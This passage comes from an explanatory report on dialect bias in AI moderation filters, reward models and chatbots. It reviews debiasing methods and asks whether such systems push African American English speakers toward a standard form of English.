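| 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 17% (equal shares of all six varieties) | 99.95% | Not needed | Not needed |

The gap almost disappeared, even under plain training, when 1 percent of the training prompts were in dialect. That is roughly 42 prompts, or eight per dialect, based on a training set of about 4,150 (nine tenths of the 4,616 SAE prompts).

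A real moderation system would probably need far more. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier only had to learn one model's version of each dialect. The task was also easy because the harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, so a classifier could score well by telling the two collections apart.

Kim and colleagues conclude that seeing dialect examples more often matters more than concentrating on the worst group, because GroupDRO added less than a point to what balanced sampling achieved. But the evidence that balanced sampling itself helped is weak. At 99.5 percent SAE, worst-group accuracy varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19.7 points for plain training and 16.6 for balanced sampling. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

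√(19.7²/10 + 16.6²/10) ≈ 8 points,

which is larger than the 6-point gain. The improvement from SAE-only to fully balanced training, at 32 points, is much too large to be chance.

Fully balanced data would be expensive, and Kim and colleagues consider it infeasible for marginalised dialects because too little text exists. Balanced sampling needs no new text, but developers have to know which dialect each training example is in.

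### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Earlier repairs, mostly from 2020 and 2021, tried to stop classifiers from treating dialect as a sign of toxicity. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training. In their system, an encoder turns each tweet into numbers, from which a classifier predicts toxicity and an "adversary" predicts whether the tweet is in AAE. The researchers alternated between training the adversary to recognise AAE and training the encoder and classifier to minimise

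α × (loss on toxicity) + (1 − α) × (loss for failing to make the adversary answer "50 percent").

Xia and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier against an adversary that tries to detect dialect, with α set at 0.05. If this training succeeds, the adversary can only guess, so the classifier can't use dialect as a clue either. The table shows how often classifiers wrongly called African American English (AAE) tweets abusive or offensive. Xia and colleagues assumed that all the tweets from the Blodgett collection were harmless.

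| Training dataset | AAE tweets tested | Plain training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Blodgett collection | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Blodgett collection | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about one point on each dataset. It reduced false positives with the Founta data but not with the Davidson data, where annotators had labelled 97 percent of the AAE test tweets toxic. Only 49 AAE tweets in that test set were harmless, so the rise in the false positive rate from 38.3 to 42.6 percent amounts to about two tweets. But false positives also rose slightly on the much larger Blodgett sample, so the small test set doesn't fully explain the result. A classifier trained on almost no harmless AAE has little chance of learning to recognize it.

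The method also removed only part of the dialect information. The adversary became 2 to 10 points less accurate at recognising AAE, and when Xia and colleagues continued training, the toxicity classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. They did not report false positives for white-aligned tweets, so their results don't show how far the gap between dialects closed.

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. Suppose 100 tweets contain a phrase and annotators labelled 90 of them offensive. A classifier will learn that the phrase itself is offensive. If each of the ten harmless tweets counts nine times, the two labels balance and the phrase no longer predicts either label. *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media* applied this idea to two-word phrases, using an algorithm that set the weights for all the tweets together and penalised large weights.

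On the Davidson dataset, reweighting lowered the average predicted probability of "offensive" from 36.0 to 19.3 percent for AAE-aligned tweets and from 14.3 to 10.6 percent for white-aligned ones. The ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.8. The classifier's F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate, fell from 91 to 86. This drop may overstate how much worse the classifier became, because the same annotators labeled the training and test data, so a classifier that stops reproducing their mistakes scores lower.

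A repair can reduce the relative gap between groups and still leave dialect speakers worse off. On a dataset labelled for racism and sexism, reweighting lowered the ratio of the average probability of the "sexism" label for AAE-aligned tweets to that for white-aligned tweets from 2.9 to 2.6. But the probability rose for both groups, from 16.2 to 23.5 percent for AAE-aligned tweets and from 5.5 to 9.2 percent for white-aligned ones.

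Other experiments from the same period also found that results depended on the dataset. *Differential Tweetment* (2021) tested adversarial training and preferential sampling, which repeats or drops training examples so that toxic labels are equally common in both dialects. Accuracy stayed high and bias against AAE often fell, but the effects varied widely between datasets. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025), written in 2020, found that success depended heavily on how researchers had built the training data.

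These studies are hard to compare because their methods differ. Xia and colleagues used the usual 80 percent cut-off on the Blodgett estimator to decide which tweets were in AAE, while *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) used 60 percent.

Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2021 that existing methods did little to prevent biased behaviour and that correcting the labels worked better. As a proof of concept, they used a language model to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, then corrected the original tweets' labels based on how a classifier labelled the translations. This weakened the link between AAE and toxicity, but it relied on the translations keeping the meaning of the originals and on the classifier labelling them correctly.

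### Adjusting a trained model

A newer method, activation steering, changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, researchers recorded the numbers inside each layer of a chat model as it processed AAE tweets and their SAE translations. They then calculated

dialect direction = average of (state after AAE text − state after SAE text).

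When the model runs, the method adds a multiple of this direction in the four layers that most affect its choice of dialect.

The researchers tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After an AAE opening, steering made the models choose an AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often, compared with 6 to 12 points for fine-tuning. The steered models still chose the SAE continuation 34 to 50 percent of the time. After an SAE opening, their preference for SAE fell by no more than 3 points, so steering did not just push them toward AAE regardless of the opening.

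Three AAE speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73 percent of the time and the unsteered version 10 percent. They also rated the steered text as exaggerated less often.

Of the tasks tested, sentiment labelling was the closest to filtering. Before steering, the models gave an AAE tweet and its SAE translation the same sentiment label 51 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the model. Steering raised this to between 63 and 86 percent. Matching labels can still both be wrong, and the researchers did not test harm classifiers or reward models. Steering also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which customers of a closed service don't have.

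Reward models are usually built on language models, so developers could try steering them in the same way. They could also add training pairs in which AAE speakers have written one reply in both dialects, and mark the SAE version as better in half the pairs and the AAE version in the other half. The average loss on these pairs would be

−½ log P(SAE preferred) − ½ log P(AAE preferred),

which is lowest when both versions get the same score. Such pairs could reduce a preference for either dialect. They would not necessarily help a reward model tell a good AAE answer from a bad one, the task on which Mire and colleagues found lower accuracy.

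### Adapters, conversion and separate cut-offs

An adapter is a small set of extra layers that developers insert into a trained model. In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) trained adapters to give a dialect sentence nearly the same internal representation as its Standard American English (SAE) equivalent. The existing model can then process the sentence as if it were SAE. Each adapter needed only 1,000 sentence pairs and about half an hour of training on a consumer graphics card.

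Held and colleagues tested the adapters on seven general language tasks. The adapter raised the average AAE score from 74.7 to 77.5, closing about a third of the gap with the SAE score of 83.5. Scores rose by 3.9 points for Singaporean English but by less than half a point for Indian and Nigerian English.

These results are weak evidence that adapters would improve a harm classifier. More than three quarters of the AAE gain came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. On sentiment analysis, which is closer to toxicity detection, the score fell from 92.1 to 91.9. The rule-based program Multi-VALUE produced the dialect text, so it lacked the changes in topic and style that often accompany real dialect. Kim and colleagues suggest using such adapters in image-prompt filters but did not test them there.

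Each adapter handles one dialect, so the operator has to know when to use it. *DADA* (2023) avoids this problem by training nearly 200 adapters for individual grammatical features and letting the model combine them. This improved results consistently across five English dialects.

Conversion rewrites the message instead of changing the model. An operator could convert an AAE post into SAE and score the converted version, leaving the published post as it was. With perfect conversion, a filter would have the same error rates for both dialects. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, perfect conversion would have cut NSFW-T's false positive rate for AAE prompts from 32 to 16 percent, but it would also have cut the share of harmful AAE prompts the filter caught from 88 to 72 percent. OpenAI's moderation service would have caught 30 percent of the harmful AAE prompts instead of 27 percent.

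*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes an existing system that converts users' questions about privacy policies into SAE, and argues that conversion "erases the dialect" instead of reducing bias against it. This objection is strongest when a chatbot answers the converted text, because the user may get a reply to something they didn't write. It is weaker when a filter uses the SAE version only to calculate a score, though a mistranslation could still lead to the wrong decision.

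Converting a message requires guessing the writer's dialect, even if the converter runs on every message. In AAE, *She been married*, with stress on *been*, means that she is still married, but an SAE writer who left out "has" may mean only that she was married at some point. Written text usually doesn't show stress, so the converter has to guess the dialect before it can translate the sentence.

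Separate cut-offs also require the operator to guess each message's dialect, to decide which cut-off applies. *DADA* notes that even the best systems distinguish well-documented varieties of English with relatively low accuracy. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 messages are in AAE, and a detector recognises 80 percent of these but also labels 5 percent of the others as AAE. It would apply the AAE cut-off to 400 AAE messages and 475 others, and miss 100 AAE messages. If the AAE cut-off were more lenient, people could also get an abusive message through by adding a few dialect features.

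*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that dialect detection can serve as a proxy for race. A platform that labelled each user's dialect to treat users fairly would be collecting sensitive guesses about them. Researchers also have to label dialect, but they can do so on a test set without attaching the label to a person's account.

### Different annotators and clearer instructions

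If annotators misread AAE, developers can give them more information. Sap and colleagues found that telling annotators a tweet's dialect made them less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. Developers can also choose annotators who know the dialect and would not need to be told.

Chance and Chang used community members' labels to evaluate moderation models, not to train them, so their study doesn't show how much training on such labels would improve a filter. The dataset keeps every annotator's answer, which lets researchers see where community members disagree.

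Community labels are also expensive. Five judgments for each of 300 posts comes to 1,500, and relabelling the 100,000 tweets in the Founta dataset at the same rate would take 500,000. Developers could reduce the cost by relabelling only posts with dialect features. They would also need to recruit people who know AAE, not simply African American annotators.

Rewriting a model's instructions takes far fewer resources. Chance and Chang compared a short prompt with a longer one that defined reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs. The longer prompt raised F1 for recognising reclaimed uses by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat.

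The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their judgments. The models adopted the prompt's vocabulary but did not apply its distinctions consistently. Words such as "camaraderie" and "pride" became common in the reasons models gave for calling a slur reclaimed, but "reclamatory", which only the longer prompt contained, became the most distinctive term in their reasons for calling the n-word *derogatory*. Explanations for the three slurs also became more alike and lost details such as the affectionate tone of some uses of the b-word.

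Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They attribute the gain to a general fall in scores, not to better judgment. But the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the model may have become slightly better at separating the two. It would still miss more real abuse than before at the same cut-off.

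The longer prompt, unlike the short one, also told models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this information about the author, which platforms often don't have, instead of the definitions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test a prompt with the assumption but no definitions.

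Chance and Chang think that definitions cannot steer Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard in this way. They recommend that platforms audit a system before deploying it, and send posts to human reviewers when the meaning depends on the author's identity. Human review would cost more and take longer, and it would help only if the reviewers understood the language of the posts.

### Counterparts in courts, housing and schools

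Most of these repairs resemble something that courts or schools have tried or considered, and they often have the same weakness.

| Repair to an AI system | Human counterpart | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More dialect in training data | Courses for court reporters and teachers | May not help with dialects left out of the training |
| Adversarial training and reweighting | Language tests that avoid features on which dialects differ | Can discard useful information |
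| Activation steering | Efforts to reduce listeners' stereotypes | May not improve understanding of the grammar |
| Adapters and conversion to SAE | Interpreters | Someone has to decide when they are needed |
| Separate cut-offs | Comparing children with speakers of the same dialect | Someone has to identify the dialect |
| Community annotators | Linguists who check transcripts | Takes time and money |
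| Definitions in a prompt | Directions to jurors about Aboriginal English | Stating a rule doesn't ensure that anyone applies it well |

Repairs to AI systems are easier to evaluate than court reforms because researchers can run the same messages through a filter before and after retraining. The main accounts of court reforms seldom include measurements of their effects. Developers can also apply a successful repair to every message at once, while a training course improves only the work of the court reporters who take it.

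Housing law gives outside testers a role, and they may be able to sue if they are given false information, but people who test AI systems mostly have no such role. Researchers can send matched pairs of messages to a public moderation service, but they generally can't see how a platform uses the scores or inspect a private reward model. They also have no general right to make a company explain or correct a difference they find.

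People also have few ways to appeal an AI system's decisions. Warren Demesme could ask higher courts to review the "lawyer dog" decision, and the Ann Arbor families could sue their school board. Some social media platforms let users contest the removal of a post. But people don't learn that a training-data filter has discarded their web page or that a reward model has given their dialect a low score, so they can't contest it. Even where an appeal exists, it won't correct the error if the reviewer misreads AAE as the filter did.

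## Do these systems enforce a language standard?

Some AI systems give dialect speakers a reason to switch to standard English, but researchers have not shown that harm classifiers or reward models change how people write. Chat models use Standard American English by default, and some systems work worse for people who write in a dialect. The best evidence that people adapt comes from self-reports by users of voice assistants.

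### The argument for enforcement

Enforcing a language standard requires a norm, a penalty for departing from it and pressure to conform, but not intent. The graders in Georgia who failed essays with features of African American English may have wished the students well, but students who wanted to pass still had a reason to avoid those features.

Lippi-Green describes how American institutions subordinate dialects. In her account, the goal of standard language ideology is the "suppression of variation of all kinds". *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* applies this account to chatbots.

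Standard varieties dominate the training text, so models answer in Standard American English (SAE) by default, and people who trust automated systems may take this as a sign that SAE is the correct way to write. People who write in dialect are penalized with worse service, because a chatbot may misunderstand their messages or mistake them for abuse and refuse to answer. This matters most when people must go through a chatbot to get something else, such as a medical appointment. Users who notice the difference have an incentive to switch to SAE, called "digital code switching", even if they are less fluent in it.

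The paper presents no new data and describes digital code switching as a possibility that needs more research. Its five authors also worked on the main study of the norm, so the theory and that evidence come from the same team.

### Standard American English as the default

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and measured the share of each variety's distinctive features that the replies kept. The replies kept 78 percent of the features for SAE and 72 percent for standard British English, compared with 16 percent for Indian English, 13 percent for Nigerian English and 10 percent for Kenyan English. For AAE, Irish, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English, the share was between 2 and 4 percent. The AAE messages contained 63 such features, and the replies to them contained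 two.

A model that wrote the same SAE to everyone would keep forms such as the *-s* in *that helps* when an American had used them, and would lose the features of other dialects. The high figure for SAE therefore doesn't show that the model was matching its American users. Even the British result fits this explanation, because eight of the nine British features that survived are also grammatical in SAE, and British spelling appeared in 45 percent of the British messages but only about 5 percent of the replies.

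Models newer than GPT-3.5 have a similar default. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) put general questions to ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Their software classified 66 to 79 percent of the answers as American rather than British. When they asked for British English, the software still classified 30 to 70 percent as American.

They found the same preference in 21 public datasets that developers use to train models after the initial training on web text. Where American and British English have different words or spellings, 76 percent of the examples were American. In the data for preferences, reward models and safety, the share was 81 percent.

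This comparison shows that models can disadvantage a variety that isn't stigmatised, since few people regard British spelling as a sign of ignorance. It covers two standard varieties, so it can't show how models treat AAE.

### Worse service as a penalty

Over-flagging is the most direct penalty, but it depends on the filter. NSFW-T over-flagged harmless AAE prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service did not.

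Speakers of nonstandard varieties may also get worse answers. Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers rate GPT-3.5's replies to messages in their own variety of English. On average, they rated replies to the eight varieties other than standard American and British English as 25 percent more demeaning, 19 percent more stereotyping and 15 percent more condescending. They also rated the model's comprehension 9 percent lower. AAE was an exception on stereotyping, and its speakers rated the replies among the least demeaning. Because each variety had different raters and messages, some of these gaps may reflect those differences.

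*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) measured how often models that had answered a question correctly in Standard American English also answered it correctly in other varieties. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o mini still answered 92.6 percent of these questions correctly in African American English (AAE), and the much smaller Gemma 2B answered 85.1 percent. On science questions, all three models tested lost less than 2 points in AAE.

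This method exaggerates the penalty. The SAE score is 100 percent by construction, so changes in a model's answers can only lower the AAE score. A model that sometimes changes its answer after any rewording would show a drop even if it handled both dialects equally well. A fairer comparison would also count questions the model got wrong in SAE and right in AAE.

### Do people change how they speak or write?

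Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary about voice technology. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke to get better results. Two thirds said having to do so bothered them, and about half found it frustrating.

The 93 percent figure is so high partly because the researchers chose participants who already believed that the way they spoke caused the technology to make errors. It therefore doesn't describe African American users in general. The study also concerns speech recognition, not text filters.

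Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities*, interviewed 19 AAE speakers in 2021, mostly about voice assistants. Some said that switching to standard English took effort, and one said, "I got to change me to interface with this technology". Others typed instead, asked a relative to speak for them or wanted to stop using the technology. Worse service doesn't always make people conform, since someone who gives up on a voice assistant is penalized but hasn't adopted the standard.

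The interviews contain one example closer to text filters. A participant objected that the writing tool Grammarly treats AAE as a typing error, saying, "I meant what I said."

Both studies rely on users' own accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that evaluations could measure how often users code-switch, which would provide evidence beyond those accounts. For example, a company could randomly assign some users to a chatbot that handles AAE better, then compare how many AAE features appear in each group's later messages.

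Published writing has changed since chatbots became popular, but this is weak evidence that people are conforming to a language standard. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* reports that in a large collection of online news, the phrase "delve into" appeared at most 1.69 times per million words in any year from 2018 to 2022, and 4.68 times per million in 2023. Chatbots may have written some of that text, and "delve" is standard English.

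In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such formal words at school. In this case a person, rather than a filter, was suspicious of writing that followed a written standard.

The same paper cites interviews with workers who label training data in countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria. They felt constrained by strict quality-control rules based on Western norms of language and culture. These rules are a clearer case of enforcement than a chatbot's default, because workers have to follow them to keep getting paid.

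### Is missing data to blame?

One objection is that the systems' mistakes come from seeing too little dialect text, not from ideology. Many of the AAE speakers whom Cunningham and colleagues interviewed blamed missing data, or the absence of Black people from design teams. Fleisig and colleagues offer some support for the objection, finding that across the eight varieties, GPT-3.5 tended to keep more features of those with larger potential speaker populations, which may have supplied more training text. But population explains only part of the pattern. African Americans outnumber the people of Ireland many times over, yet the model kept about as few AAE features as Irish ones.

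*Versteasch du mi?* (2026) argues that the spread of standard language, together with universal schooling and mass literacy, produced text uniform enough for a statistical model to learn from. On this view, the shortage of dialect text is a result of standardisation. That is a plausible history of the data, but it doesn't show that today's developers believe dialects are defective.

A lack of dialect text in the training data also can't explain every result. Bui and colleagues found that naming a writer's German dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. A model can read in standard German that someone speaks Bavarian without understanding Bavarian, so the prejudice more likely comes from what people have written about dialect speakers.

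The objection therefore applies more to the word "ideology" than to "enforcement". A user whose harmless message is blocked has the same reason to rewrite it whether the cause is prejudice or a shortage of examples. The cause matters more to developers, who have to choose a remedy.

### Errors in both directions

AI systems don't appear to enforce SAE consistently, since their errors don't consistently disadvantage dialect. OpenAI's moderation service missed more harm in AAE, and most of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored human-written AAE texts higher than their SAE versions.

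Failing to detect abuse written in dialect can also harm dialect speakers, but it gives nobody a reason to write in SAE. If anything, it gives abusive writers a reason to use dialect. Evidence of under-detection therefore supports the claim that these systems protect people unequally. To show that they enforce a language standard, a study would have to find that they penalise harmless dialect or reward SAE.

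Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems over-flag and under-detect for the same reason, because they judge a message's form instead of its function. Form means vocabulary and other surface features, and function means what the message does, such as threatening someone or asking a child to keep a secret. If they are right, a filter could enforce a language standard without anyone intending it, because changing only the wording of a harmless message would change how the filter treats it.

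A keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models were tested in eleven languages on sentences from HateCheck and its multilingual version. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate, such as replies that quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing.

The researchers measured the four learned systems mainly by the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A system that guesses scores 0.5. The researchers compared this probability with native speakers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. The table shows results in three of the languages for PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 17 languages.

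| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences flagged | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| Hateful sentences missed | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| Ranking score | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers' balanced accuracy | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

PolyGuard flagged the most harmless sentences in Arabic and the fewest in Hindi. It missed the most hateful sentences in Hindi, followed by Arabic, so its results on harmless sentences alone are not enough to judge which language it treated best.

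The results are weaker evidence about the cause. A system can rank sentences badly because it judges by form or because it understands the language poorly. The two larger guard models were much better than the smallest one in nine languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, which suggests that poor understanding is at least part of the problem. All three guard models were also working outside their intended task of judging requests to chatbots.

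Sabadin and colleagues did not compare dialects of any language. They argue that AAE is a variety of English, the best-resourced language, so a shortage of data can't be the whole problem. But AAE itself is scarce in training data. They also did not test their prediction that systems judging text by its function would treat languages more evenly, because suitable test sets don't yet exist for harms such as grooming and scams.

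All three authors have a stake in the argument through Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour online. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding is its co-founder and chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior advisor. They disclose these roles and did not test any Tuteliq product.

### What AAE speakers want from a chatbot

Many AAE speakers may prefer answers in SAE. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 AAE speakers to answer hard questions about two short videos. A simulated assistant offered help in AAE for one video and in SAE for the other. Participants could accept the assistant's answer or rely on their own memory.

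The 399 participants who recognised that one assistant was using AAE accepted help from the SAE assistant slightly more often (*d* = 0.12). They also trusted it more (0.19) and found it less frustrating (0.21). Their overall preference for it was stronger (0.44).

GPT-4 wrote the AAE phrases. Other participants had screened them, but one person still said the result "sounds like a joke and not natural". The experiment therefore can't distinguish a preference for SAE from a dislike of imitated AAE. Other participants found the AAE assistant relatable.

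*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) found that Black Americans wanted at least the option of communicating in AAE with popular AI tools. People can want that option and still prefer SAE for a factual task.

One reply to the objection is that people can want answers in SAE without accepting worse treatment of their own messages. A weaker reply is that the preference for SAE itself reflects standard language ideology. Some comments fit this, including one that the AAE assistant seemed not to know "how to speak proper English". But if every preference for SAE counts as ideology, no survey of AAE speakers could count against the claim.

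Offering a choice also has problems. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate each user's style, native speakers rated its replies as more stereotyping, and they rated GPT-4's imitations as more stereotyping still. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* accepts that companies have no clearly right default. Imitation can stereotype or appropriate a dialect, while a model that never uses the dialect denies its speakers an option. Reward models could make models more likely to avoid the dialect, since those tested by Mire and colleagues favoured SAE replies even when software had converted the prompt into AAE.

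### The practical value of a shared standard

Milroy accepts that a shared standard has practical value, which could justify making SAE a chatbot's default. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* objects that schools have used the same reasoning, and that prioritising SAE has harmed Black students' academic achievement and sense of identity. The paper warns that chatbots could have similar effects worldwide, but cites no evidence that they have.

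A more persuasive view separates how a system writes from how it treats what people write. The need for widely understood answers is a reason for a chatbot to reply in SAE, but it doesn't justify a filter blocking a harmless AAE message or a chatbot misreading one.

A default chosen for convenience should also change when a user asks for another variety. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o for British English, software still classified 45 percent of its answers to more formal questions as American. When another researcher asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it produced an exaggerated version that drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin. These failures may reflect a lack of ability as much as a preference for SAE, but either way the user doesn't get the requested variety.

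One AAE speaker interviewed by Cunningham and colleagues left autocorrect off for text messages but loved having corrections in emails and Microsoft Word. Software that offers standard English is a convenience when the user can decide when to accept it, but people who post on a moderated platform can't turn off its filter in the same way.
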